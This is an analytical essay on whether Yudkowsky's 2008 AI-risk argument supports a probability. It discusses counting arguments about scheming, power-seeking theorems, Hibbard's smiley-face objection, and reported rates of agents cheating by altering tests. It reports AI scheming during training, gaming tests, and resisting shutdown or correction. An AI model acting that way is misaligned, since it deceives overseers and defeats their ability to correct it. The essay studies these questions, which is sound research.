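Yudkowsky reasoned the same way about aliens. He meant "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" only as a claim that an alien mind would probably fall outside the small region of minds that have one, though it sounds like a very specific forecast. Shulman objected in the comments that traits useful to many kinds of creature will recur, and that humans are likely to have a good number of them. If humour is one of these traits, it could be common among the minds that actually evolve, even if it is rare among possible minds.

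Yudkowsky did not apply the idea to friendliness in this essay, but someone could easily do so. They could argue that people pay so much attention to friendly minds that they overestimate what share of possible minds are friendly, and that predicting "it will not be friendly" just avoids that mistake.

The lottery example depends on knowing that a machine mixes the balls thoroughly enough to make every combination about equally likely. If we learned that the organisers always drew the first six balls they had loaded, there would still be 8,145,060 possible combinations, but we would no longer give them equal odds. No comparable process makes all AI designs equally likely.

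When we don't know the process, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as Yudkowsky's third example shows. He argued that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably get from below human ability to far above it in less than a week or more than a century. The times in between cover only a small part of the scale if it counts in powers of ten, as his did. He added that a faster AI would overtake any that needed more than a century. That last step is an ordinary prediction, since it assumes that a faster AI will exist. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

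Suppose we know only that the rise will take between one second and a thousand years. With only that knowledge, the chance we give to its taking less than a week depends on how we spread our belief over the range. If we spread it evenly over the years, the chance is about one in 52,000. If we spread it evenly over powers of ten, so that one to ten seconds gets the same weight as one to ten years, the chance is about 55%.

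*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes this objection using a much older puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it. It is one third if we choose the chord's two ends at random, one half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles there, and one quarter if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until somebody says how to draw the chord, and the post's author thinks the same is true of an AI's goals.

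A reader replied that Bertrand's puzzle does not make friendly AI likely, because almost any sensible way of dividing up the possible goals gives friendly ones a very small share. Giving them a large share, the reader argued, would require building a lot of specific information about people into the method. The author answered that this is just a counting argument about counting arguments. The reader's point still has some force, because the puzzle's three answers are fairly close together, and a result that holds under every reasonable method deserves more trust than one that holds under a single method.

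But the author also gave a better answer, using legs as an analogy. Of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most might produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that exist, because natural selection favored them. A trait's share of the possibilities could therefore be tiny under every sensible way of counting and still be a poor guide to how often a real process produces it.

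### The dispute over counting arguments

The current round of the dispute began in February 2024, when *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacked a newer argument related to the one from mind design space. The newer argument is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it is waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had written that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal and do equally well. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so without other information one should expect training to produce one.

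Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. A neural network can fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, and nearly all of them give nonsense on new examples. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that has memorised the examples and learned nothing else. Yet in an experiment they used, a network learned to add four-digit numbers after seeing only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to get those 992 right and give any answers to the rest has about 430 million digits, and the share of them that gets even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute.

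Networks can represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on everything else, yet they were often very similar internally to networks that worked well. Ordinary training finds the good networks even though there are bad ones all around them.

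The experiments show that training does not pick evenly from all the solutions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope went further and concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their main argument does not support that estimate, because if the principle of indifference is worthless, it cannot justify a low probability of scheming any more than a high one. They also gave some positive reasons, including that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But they only sketched these reasons and left the details for a later post. Their title is also too broad, since an AI could do great harm without scheming.

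Defenders of counting replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, argued that we should count the settings of a network's internal numbers, not the functions it could compute. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. One can then use the same count to ask which goals are most common, and Hubinger thought there was still reason to worry about schemers.

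A later reply, apparently by the researcher Steven Byrnes, defended the count in another way. It argued that a list of arbitrary goals from "aardvark" onwards is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and that an AI with any goal on the long list could do well in training by pretending to be helpful. However, it conceded that counting arguments provide only "negligible evidence" of doom if an AI is not capable of knowingly pretending for the sake of some other goal.

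Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the issue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement explains that an AI may aim at something other than what its makers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training". One critic asked why this reasoning would not also rule out things that plainly work, such as AI assistants following instructions in languages absent from the data used to teach them to follow instructions.

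The critic also cited an AI trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The AI learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. A defender of the book's argument answered that even after giving more weight to the solutions that training prefers, the undesirable ones still far outnumber the desirable ones. That may be true, but the dispute is then about the weights, which nobody in the exchange had measured for an AI's goals.

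Thorstad raised similar doubts about the most mathematical version of the argument. A reward function gives a score to each situation an AI could be in, and in 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, an AI might have a choice between entering a room that contains several situations and letting itself be shut down, which is a single situation it can never leave. Shuffling the scores among the situations in every possible way usually puts the highest score in the room, because more of the situations are there, so most of the shuffled functions favour avoiding shutdown.

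Thorstad disputes only what the theorem can predict about an AI that someone has trained. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four scores to the four acts, and 18 of them give a crime the highest score. This gives no reason to think that he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

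He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either the danger has a very easy solution, or an intelligent AI would regard all of Dreamland as more or less one situation, and counting situations is a poor guide to what it would do. As with the lottery player, the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided.

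### What training on human text changes

When Yudkowsky mapped the space of possible minds in 2008, it was natural to imagine an AI whose makers wrote its goals by hand. The makers of today's language models start by training them to predict huge amounts of human writing. This changes which minds people are likely to build, because a system that predicts human writing well has to capture much of what people value. It does not change the share of possible minds that are friendly.

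Thorstad argues that this weakens the stock examples of misunderstood instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls "far from the best", and asked whether it would give people tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The AI that Yudkowsky's sceptic described in 2001, which exterminates humanity to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, makes the same mistake about what its users want.

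A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act, though, because a schemer would give the same answer. And if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could understand human values without sharing them. The thirty features in the toy calculation would then be easy for it to learn, and the hard part would be getting it to act on them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is pessimistic even about AIs trained in this way. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response, the book's central thesis is that AIs made with anything like current methods will be alien beings whose preferences differ greatly from human ones. The critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. But the thesis is at least about what a particular kind of training produces, rather than how many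 of all possible minds are unfriendly.

In the discussion of the May 2026 post, the reader who had defended counting gave an example, with made-up figures, in which very few possible minds are friendly but a friendly AI is still about as likely as not. The reader put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10 to the power of 9,999. Training on human text raised that chance to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. Nearly all of the difference between the first figure and the last depends on what one believes about training.

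## How does the 2008 chapter argue for danger without a number?

Yudkowsky's own argument in the AI chapter is mostly about the people who build AI and the mistakes they make. He opened his companion chapter on biases by remarking that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so the worry is that they will do it by accident. People might well press a button that would cause a global catastrophe if they were confident that it did something else. In the AI chapter, he tried to show how a powerful AI could become such a button.

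Many steps in his argument show only that a disaster is possible. Others show that one course of action is worse than another. In a few places he says that something is likely, and the argument needs more claims of that kind.

### Why people misjudge machines

Yudkowsky thought AI's reputation for huge promises and embarrassing failures raised the question of why people so easily believe they understand AI when they don't. Most observers conclude instead that AI is hard. But making a star out of hydrogen is also hard, and nobody laughs at astronomers, because they never promised to do it.

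His main explanation was anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in nonhuman things. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they could predict it by imagining themselves in its place. People still do this without noticing. As evidence, the printed chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. The subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, they described God as being in one place at a time and doing one thing after another. Another group read the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They also treated the computer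 as human-like, though significantly less than the others had treated God.

Yudkowsky concluded that people picture an AI as a sort of person even when they consciously believe it is nothing like one. The experiment supports this for casual imagination. But its subjects were retelling short stories, which requires putting events in some order, and were not predicting the behaviour of a machine they had built and could test. The experiment shows that the mistake is possible, and probably common among the public, but not how often engineers would make it at work.

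Yudkowsky also thought people could repeat the mistake after someone pointed it out. Covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. If told that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might answer that an advanced alien would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. But a creature that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because the illustrator still attributes a human preference to the alien, now as its reason for changing its desires. Somebody who expects a very intelligent AI to discover kindness may be making the same mistake.

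### The builder's mistaken belief

If people cannot predict an AI by imagining themselves in its place, they need another method. No method works for every program, because the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, as they do when they build a bridge they know will carry 30 tons.

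Yudkowsky contrasted them with alchemists, who expected a sequence of chemicals to turn lead into gold but could not say how much lead would make how much gold, or why the same chemicals should not turn gold into lead. The comparison shows that an understood design deserves more trust than a mysterious one, but not that mysterious designs usually fail. Brewers, for example, made good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, although they could throw away a bad batch.

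He put some early enthusiasts for neural networks among the alchemists. They had believed that layers of simple artificial neurons would be "intelligent" if trained by backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through its layers and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce them. The enthusiasts may have had poor reasons, but they were closer to the truth than he allowed, since today's most capable AI is based on networks trained this way.

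He supposed that researchers might build AI by gradually accumulating algorithms that happen to work, much as natural selection built the human brain, without deeply understanding how the whole system operates. In this scenario, they succeed in making the program intelligent and believe it will be friendly, although they have no clear idea of what would make it friendly, or even of what they mean by the word.

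This mistaken belief is the chapter's main route to disaster, because builders who wrongly think they have succeeded will switch the machine on. In the version Bostrom and Ćirković printed, Yudkowsky calls this "One path leading to global catastrophe" and asks readers to "imagine" the researchers who take it. In both phrases he claims only that this could happen, and he does not try to show how many builders would take this path.

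He described another route, in which the builders give little thought to friendliness because they don't expect the machine to be powerful enough to hurt them. The word "intelligence" makes people think of the difference between Einstein and a village idiot, but he wrote that the two would fit inside a small dot on a scale from an amoeba to a human. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun forget that it took intelligence to invent guns. This is a good reason not to assume that a much smarter machine would be harmless, so it too shows that harm is possible.

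### Giant cheesecakes

We cannot predict what an AI would do just from knowing that it has great power. Yudkowsky made fun of people who forget this with an imagined argument: a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This skips the question of whether the machine would want to bake them.

His first serious example is an argument for his own side: a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome all human resistance and wipe out humanity, so we should not build AI. This leaves out the same step as the argument that we should build a powerful AI because it could save millions of lives with new medicines. Anyone who takes the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy seriously has to give up many frightening predictions as well as the cheerful ones.

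Yudkowsky then admitted that talk of an AI's "motives" is borrowed from human psychology. He preferred to speak of optimisation processes and their targets. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict a single turn, but you can confidently predict that you will reach the airport. Similarly, someone who knew an AI's target could predict the result of its work even if they weren't clever enough to predict the steps. But the prediction is only as good as their knowledge of the target. Yudkowsky told readers not to invent reasons why optimisation processes in general would be friendly, and recalled the biologists before the 1960s who wrongly expected natural selection to do all sorts of nice things. His advice gives no grounds for predicting what target a particular team would give its machine.

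Yudkowsky argued that an AI given a good target could keep it. A common objection was that a powerful AI could rewrite its own program and remove any restriction. He answered that this repeats the cheesecake fallacy, because an AI that is able to remove a restriction may not want to. A more serious worry was that the AI would make a mistake while rewriting itself. Engineers had faced a similar problem with chips of 155 million transistors, which they could not repair after manufacture. They verified the designs with a combination of human guidance and computer-checked proof, and he suggested that an AI might verify changes to itself in a similar way. He offered this only as an argument that Friendly AI is possible.

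In the same passage he made one of his few direct comparisons of likelihood. He wrote that there might be reasons why people could never build a Friendly AI, but that it was "still more likely" that the problem could be solved but "no one will get around to solving it in time". He didn't give a probability for either of these bad outcomes, so he could have thought them 1% and 2% likely, or 30% and 60%.

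### Building the wrong thing, or building it wrongly

Yudkowsky sorted failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if it worked as planned. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does.

Yudkowsky illustrated philosophical failure with the first communists, whom he described as idealists with no Soviet example to learn from. They believed that communism would make people happier and richer. A programmer with the same confidence in a political system, whether communism or libertarianism, might build an AI to put it into effect. If the programmer instead gave the AI the aim of making people better off, the AI could discover that the system did not work and drop it. An AI whose aim was the system itself would keep putting it into effect. The example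 shows that well-meaning and intelligent people can make this mistake, but not how many AI researchers would. Yudkowsky himself doubted that the crude version would tempt anyone who understood decision theory.

The 2008 chapter illustrates technical failure with a famous story about the US Army. In the story, researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, so they trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had kept back as a test. But when the Pentagon tried it on other pictures, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all their tank photographs on cloudy days and all their photographs of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

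Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, because he could not find a first-hand report. It almost certainly is. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, considers a real collection of military images as a possible source, but rules it out because somebody had already printed the story in 1992 and called it a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, gathers many contradictory versions. In some, the network detects the angle of the shadows, because the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty field after lunch. In others, the laboratory developed two rolls of film differently, or the task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The investigation concludes that the story probably began in the 1960s, when at a conference the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about early neural network research.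 The researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

This kind of error does happen, even if the tank incident did not. The same investigation quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, on a friend in Italy whose machine could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the two sets had different kinds of notes in one corner of the page, and the friend confirmed that the machine had been using them. Yudkowsky only needed such an error to be possible, so his argument is little weaker without the tank story. But a legend cannot show how often the error happens or how often builders miss it.

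### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more powerful machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reward the powerful machines and unhappiness would punish them. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might also count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the machine was weak, it could get its reward only by pleasing people, and everything would seem fine. Once it could rearrange matter on a large scale, it could get far more reward by covering the galaxy with tiny smileys.

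His wording grows stronger through the passage. The published sentences, as quoted in the later critique *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, begin with what the AI "may be able to" do and end with an AI that "produces catastrophic results". He drops the "may" without giving any reason in between to think the outcome more likely.

Hibbard complained as soon as the draft appeared in June 2006. He wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny smileys would not fool it. In 2004 he had also replaced the hard-wired version with one in which the machine keeps learning what counts as human happiness, guided by whether people agree with it.

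Yudkowsky answered that the problem was common to this way of training machines in general. "The AI is not given the code, to look it over," he wrote. The AI is the code, so if its makers have written the wrong thing, it has no correct version to check itself against. He then distinguished between telling two things apart and sorting them as people would wish. Suppose the training examples are pictures of three human smiles, labelled good, and some dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled bad. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits every example, and so does a rule that accepts both smiles and smileys. A superintelligence could easily see the difference between a smile and a smiley, but the pictures don't show which rule its makers intended. Its makers would not have corrected it in time either, because there were no molecular smileys around during its training.

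Hibbard replied on 15 June that Yudkowsky had refuted one bad method and treated that as a refutation of all reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a general description of a problem that very different methods can solve. He thought human brains work by reinforcement learning. He also found the scenario inconsistent, since the machine is intelligent enough to rule the world yet too stupid to know that a smiley is not a person. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do.

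Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about what a machine can learn. Present language models are good at interpreting what people mean, and when Thorstad asked one about curing cancer, it recognized that giving people tumours was not the intention. But Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a machine that understands people. If the part of the machine that hands out rewards counts smileys, the machine may understand that people would object and still collect the reward. In 2004 Hibbard changed the reward to human agreement, but that moves the difficulty to what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky illustrated this by imagining tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

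Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard put a likelihood on failure. Yudkowsky argued in his first reply that Hibbard's proposal "destroys the world", which is blunter than anything in his printed discussion of it. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and wrote that "more likely" was about the best one could get. He was not sure that his 2001 design would inevitably fail, but said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from it.

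### Do trained systems miss the point in practice?

The evidence for technical failure no longer depends on a legend, because testers can now count how often trained systems do what a task literally asks but miss its purpose. An AI agent told to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests and leave the program broken. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with results from its own safety tests, including how often leading agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

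These figures support Yudkowsky on a point he could only illustrate. Capable systems from experienced companies sometimes pursue something other than what the user wanted, and two of these models did so more than half the time. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company differ almost eightfold. This variation matters just as much, because it shows that the failure is not a fixed consequence of training machines on examples and rewards.

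It is harder still to reason from such cases to a superhuman AI. If testers found that an agent cheated in 4% of its runs, that would not imply a 4% chance of catastrophe, or even of cheating on another job, because the rate would depend on which tasks the testers chose. The testers would also have caught the agent, whereas Yudkowsky worried about a flaw that stays hidden while the machine is weak and does its damage after the machine has become too strong to correct. A low rate of cheating would be welcome, but by his reasoning it would be poor evidence of how a machine would act when it had options that no test had offered it.

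Even a low rate of cheating can matter if a system gets many chances. If it cheats in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is about 63%. In ordinary software work, somebody can find the fault and fix it. Yudkowsky thought nobody could do this with a superhuman AI, because it would resist being changed and would "probably win". He assumed it would become very capable before its makers noticed anything wrong.

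### Fermi's pile

He supported this with an episode from the history of physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court in Chicago. Whether the pile could sustain a chain reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is 1 or more. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, his team drew out a control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had said it would. He then ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing.

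Yudkowsky applied this to an AI that improves itself. He wrote of a "huge difference" between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. In the first case each round is slightly smaller than the one before, and the total, including the original improvement, comes to

1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667.

In the second case the total grows without limit as long as the ratio stays above 1. The two ratios differ by just over 0.1 per cent. Researchers could therefore make slow, steady progress for years and then see a sudden change that they could not have predicted from their past pace. He concluded that the speed of AI research is no better a guide to the speed of a working AI than the speed of physics research is to the speed of a nuclear reaction.

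The analogy shows that a sudden leap is possible, but its likelihood depends on quantities that nobody had measured. At a ratio of 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,156 rounds to double. That is about 19 minutes if a round lasts a second, but 22 years if each round requires a week of retraining. The ratio might also fall as the easy improvements run out. Fermi knew which layer would start the reaction because he had a tested theory and could measure neutrons, but Yudkowsky had no similar way to calculate when an AI would reach its threshold, or whether it would have one.

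He gave other reasons to expect a leap. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet people went to the Moon. A promising prototype might attract enough money to run on a thousand times as much hardware. And an AI might seem to leap merely because people ignore its progress until it passes the village idiot, who is only slightly less intelligent than Einstein. He concluded that sharp jumps were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", which is the chapter's clearest statement of likelihood. He called this his current opinion and admitted that he could not calculate the probability from any confirmed theory.

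### Where a word stands in for a likelihood

Taken together, the main route to catastrophe needs several things to happen, and each needs a likelihood given the ones before it.

| What has to happen | What Yudkowsky offered |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a very capable AI | Many will try hard, and "one of them will succeed" once it is possible |
| Nobody has a correct Friendly design by then | This is "still more likely" than that the problem is beyond human ability |
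| The builders wrongly believe that theirs is friendly | "One path leading to global catastrophe" |
| The AI gains ability too fast for correction | "possible, likely, and … the dominant probability" |
| It resists its makers and beats them | It "may" resist and would "probably win" |

If each of the five steps has a 0.6 chance of happening, given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is about 8%. If each has a 0.9 chance, it is about 59%. Someone could call every step "likely" in either case. This calculation covers only one route, so the total danger could be higher, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2004 against raising the same doubt at every step. But a reader who accepts his whole account still cannot tell whether he thought catastrophe was a serious risk or the expected outcome.

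He had the most evidence for the second row. He reported that in 2006 AI researchers did not regard Friendly AI as part of their problem. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among its topics but did not mention safety, even to dismiss it. Later failures had left researchers embarrassed to talk about human-level AI, and anybody working to make it friendly seemed to be boasting that they could build it. He still expected faster computers to make matters worse. This made it reasonable to expect the right design to be late, but nobody could say how late because nobody knew how long either task would take.

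Yudkowsky was careful with words like "can" and "might". The Dartmouth group had written that a significant advance "can be made" in one summer. He would not have objected to "might", but he called "can" a genuine mistake because it made the sentence a definite guess about how hard the problem was.

### Planning for the worst case

Yudkowsky didn't need a number because his main aim was to choose a strategy, and he classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one determined group, a majoritarian one needs most people, and a unanimous one needs everybody. He thought unanimous strategies were hopeless. If any single careless AI could destroy the world and no friendly one could prevent it, only a unanimous strategy would work, and disaster would come eventually. Fifty independent projects, each with a 5% chance of disaster, would have a 92% chance of at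 least one disaster among them. But he considered this situation unlikely. He thought it more plausible that the first AI to pass some threshold would settle the outcome for everybody, so one group would have to get Friendly AI right on its first attempt.

He argues for preparing for a sudden leap by comparing two mistakes. Researchers who plan for a leap lose little if progress turns out to be slow, and much of their work will still be useful. If they plan for slow progress and a leap comes, they may lose everything. In symbols, preparation is worthwhile if pL > c, where p is the chance of a sudden leap, L is the loss that preparation would prevent, and c is the value of the resources it uses. When L is the whole future of humanity, the inequality can hold even if p is small.

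This is a sound reason to do some work on Friendly AI even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as p is more than negligible and the work has some chance of succeeding. It cannot justify calling smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face", because that ranking depends on how large p is and how the other dangers compare.

Yudkowsky's practical proposal was modest: multi-year grants for brilliant young scientists who had become interested in the problem by themselves. He opposed a crash programme because he thought a hundred million dollars would attract a thousand researchers with no real curiosity about Friendly AI, who would produce "a mess of false solutions". He thought people might succeed if they learned to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

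## Is human overconfidence a reason not to state a probability?

People are often wrong when they feel certain. This is a good reason to distrust extreme probabilities, and words such as "surely", but a weaker reason to avoid moderate probabilities. A confident figure in a warning about AI could mislead readers more than no figure at all. Yudkowsky gathered much of the evidence for overconfidence in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, but he did not use it to argue that AI risk should have no number.

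Yudkowsky's first example is an imaginary explosive, Substance P, which would destroy the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. An expert who has worked with it for thirty years puts the critical strength at about 4,000 terawatts. Pressed for a range, the expert is 99% sure it is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure it is below 80,000, and calls 10 terawatts "impossible". A major 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety relied on this way of questioning experts. Yudkowsky thought the method looked perfectly reasonable but was extremely prone to human error.

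### How often are people wrong when they are sure?

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. Odds of 100:1 mean about a 99% chance of being right. Yudkowsky quotes the results, and the last column of the table below shows them as odds.

| Odds people gave | Share that should have been right | Share that was right | Odds they should have given |
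|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 75% | close to 75% | about 3:1 |
| 100:1 | 99% | 73% | 2.7:1 |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3:1 |
| 10,000:1 | 99.99% | 87% | 6.7:1 |
| 1,000,000:1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% | 9:1 |

People were fairly well calibrated from even odds up to about 3:1. Beyond that, their accuracy hardly rose until the odds passed 100:1, so answers given at 100:1 were about as reliable as answers given at 3:1. They gave odds above 50:1 for more than half of their answers, and in one experiment 30% of people gave such odds to the false statement that homicide is more common than suicide.

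Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges instead of odds. For quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as how many eggs the United States produces, people gave a low and a high figure that they were supposed to be 98% sure contained the truth. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 did. Asking for more certainty barely helped. A group told to be 99.9% sure of each limit still missed 40% of the time, and a group asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed 38% of the time.

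Experts made the same mistake on problems in their own fields. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges did. If their errors were independent, seven well-calibrated engineers would all miss only once in 128 tries. But they were all judging the same embankment, and if its foundation was unusual, they could all have been wrong for the same reason, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks.

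In a study with many more cases, doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. They gave the patients they thought most likely to have it an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Caution may explain some of the gap, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

Yudkowsky also described experiments on planning by Roger Buehler and colleagues. The researchers asked psychology students near the end of a year-long project when they expected to hand in their theses, and when they would hand them in if everything went as badly as it could. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. In a later experiment, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished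 by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

Other studies had similar results. In a 1982 review, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reported that between 20% and 50% of true values usually fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. They also found that overconfidence grew as questions became harder. Forecasts of superhuman AI may therefore be even more overconfident, since they are much harder than questions about eggs.

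### Anchors and good stories

A number can also distort the judgements that people make after hearing it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel for their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 15 and 45% when it landed on 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they are given and adjust it only until they reach an answer that sounds plausible. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

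An absurd number could influence answers as much as a sensible one. Other experimenters had people consider either the year 1215 or the year 1992, then asked them when Einstein first visited the United States. These years moved the answers as much as the more plausible 1905 and 1939 did. In the Substance P example, the anchor is the expert's own first guess of 4,000 terawatts. The expert moves up and down from there until the figures sound improbable, and so gives too narrow a range.

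Anchoring is probably the best argument for withholding a figure. If the Institute had announced a 40% chance of catastrophe in 2008, some readers would have settled on 30% or 50% without any evidence of their own. But people already have ideas about AI. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries, and he suspected that a whole film would affect people's judgement far more than a brief glimpse of a number. Readers who get no estimate may therefore be anchored to something worse. And unlike a random number, an estimate by someone who has studied the subject may contain some information.

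Films are convincing partly because of their detail, although adding detail to a story should make it less probable. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 88 students, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be the first than the second.

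Perhaps the students had misunderstood the question, but Yudkowsky described another experiment that rules out two of the obvious misunderstandings. A die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R) is rolled 20 times, and the subject wins $25 if the sequence they chose appears. Of 125 students choosing among RGRRR, GRGRRR and GRRRRR, 65% chose GRGRRR, presumably because it has the most green and so looks most like the die. But GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so RGRRR appears whenever GRGRRR does. RGRRR has about a 0.8% chance of coming up on any given five rolls, and requiring a green roll just before it reduces the chance to about 0.5%.

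Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in the early 1980s, one group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave its more detailed forecast significantly higher probabilities.

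Vivid accounts of AI catastrophe can mislead readers in the same way. Someone who remembers the example of a galaxy covered in tiny smiley faces may think disaster more likely because the picture is so clear, though that exact disaster is very improbable. Yudkowsky pointed out that reassurances can be too detailed as well. If someone tells us that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and the failure of any one of them could kill everyone, each extra condition should make us more worried.

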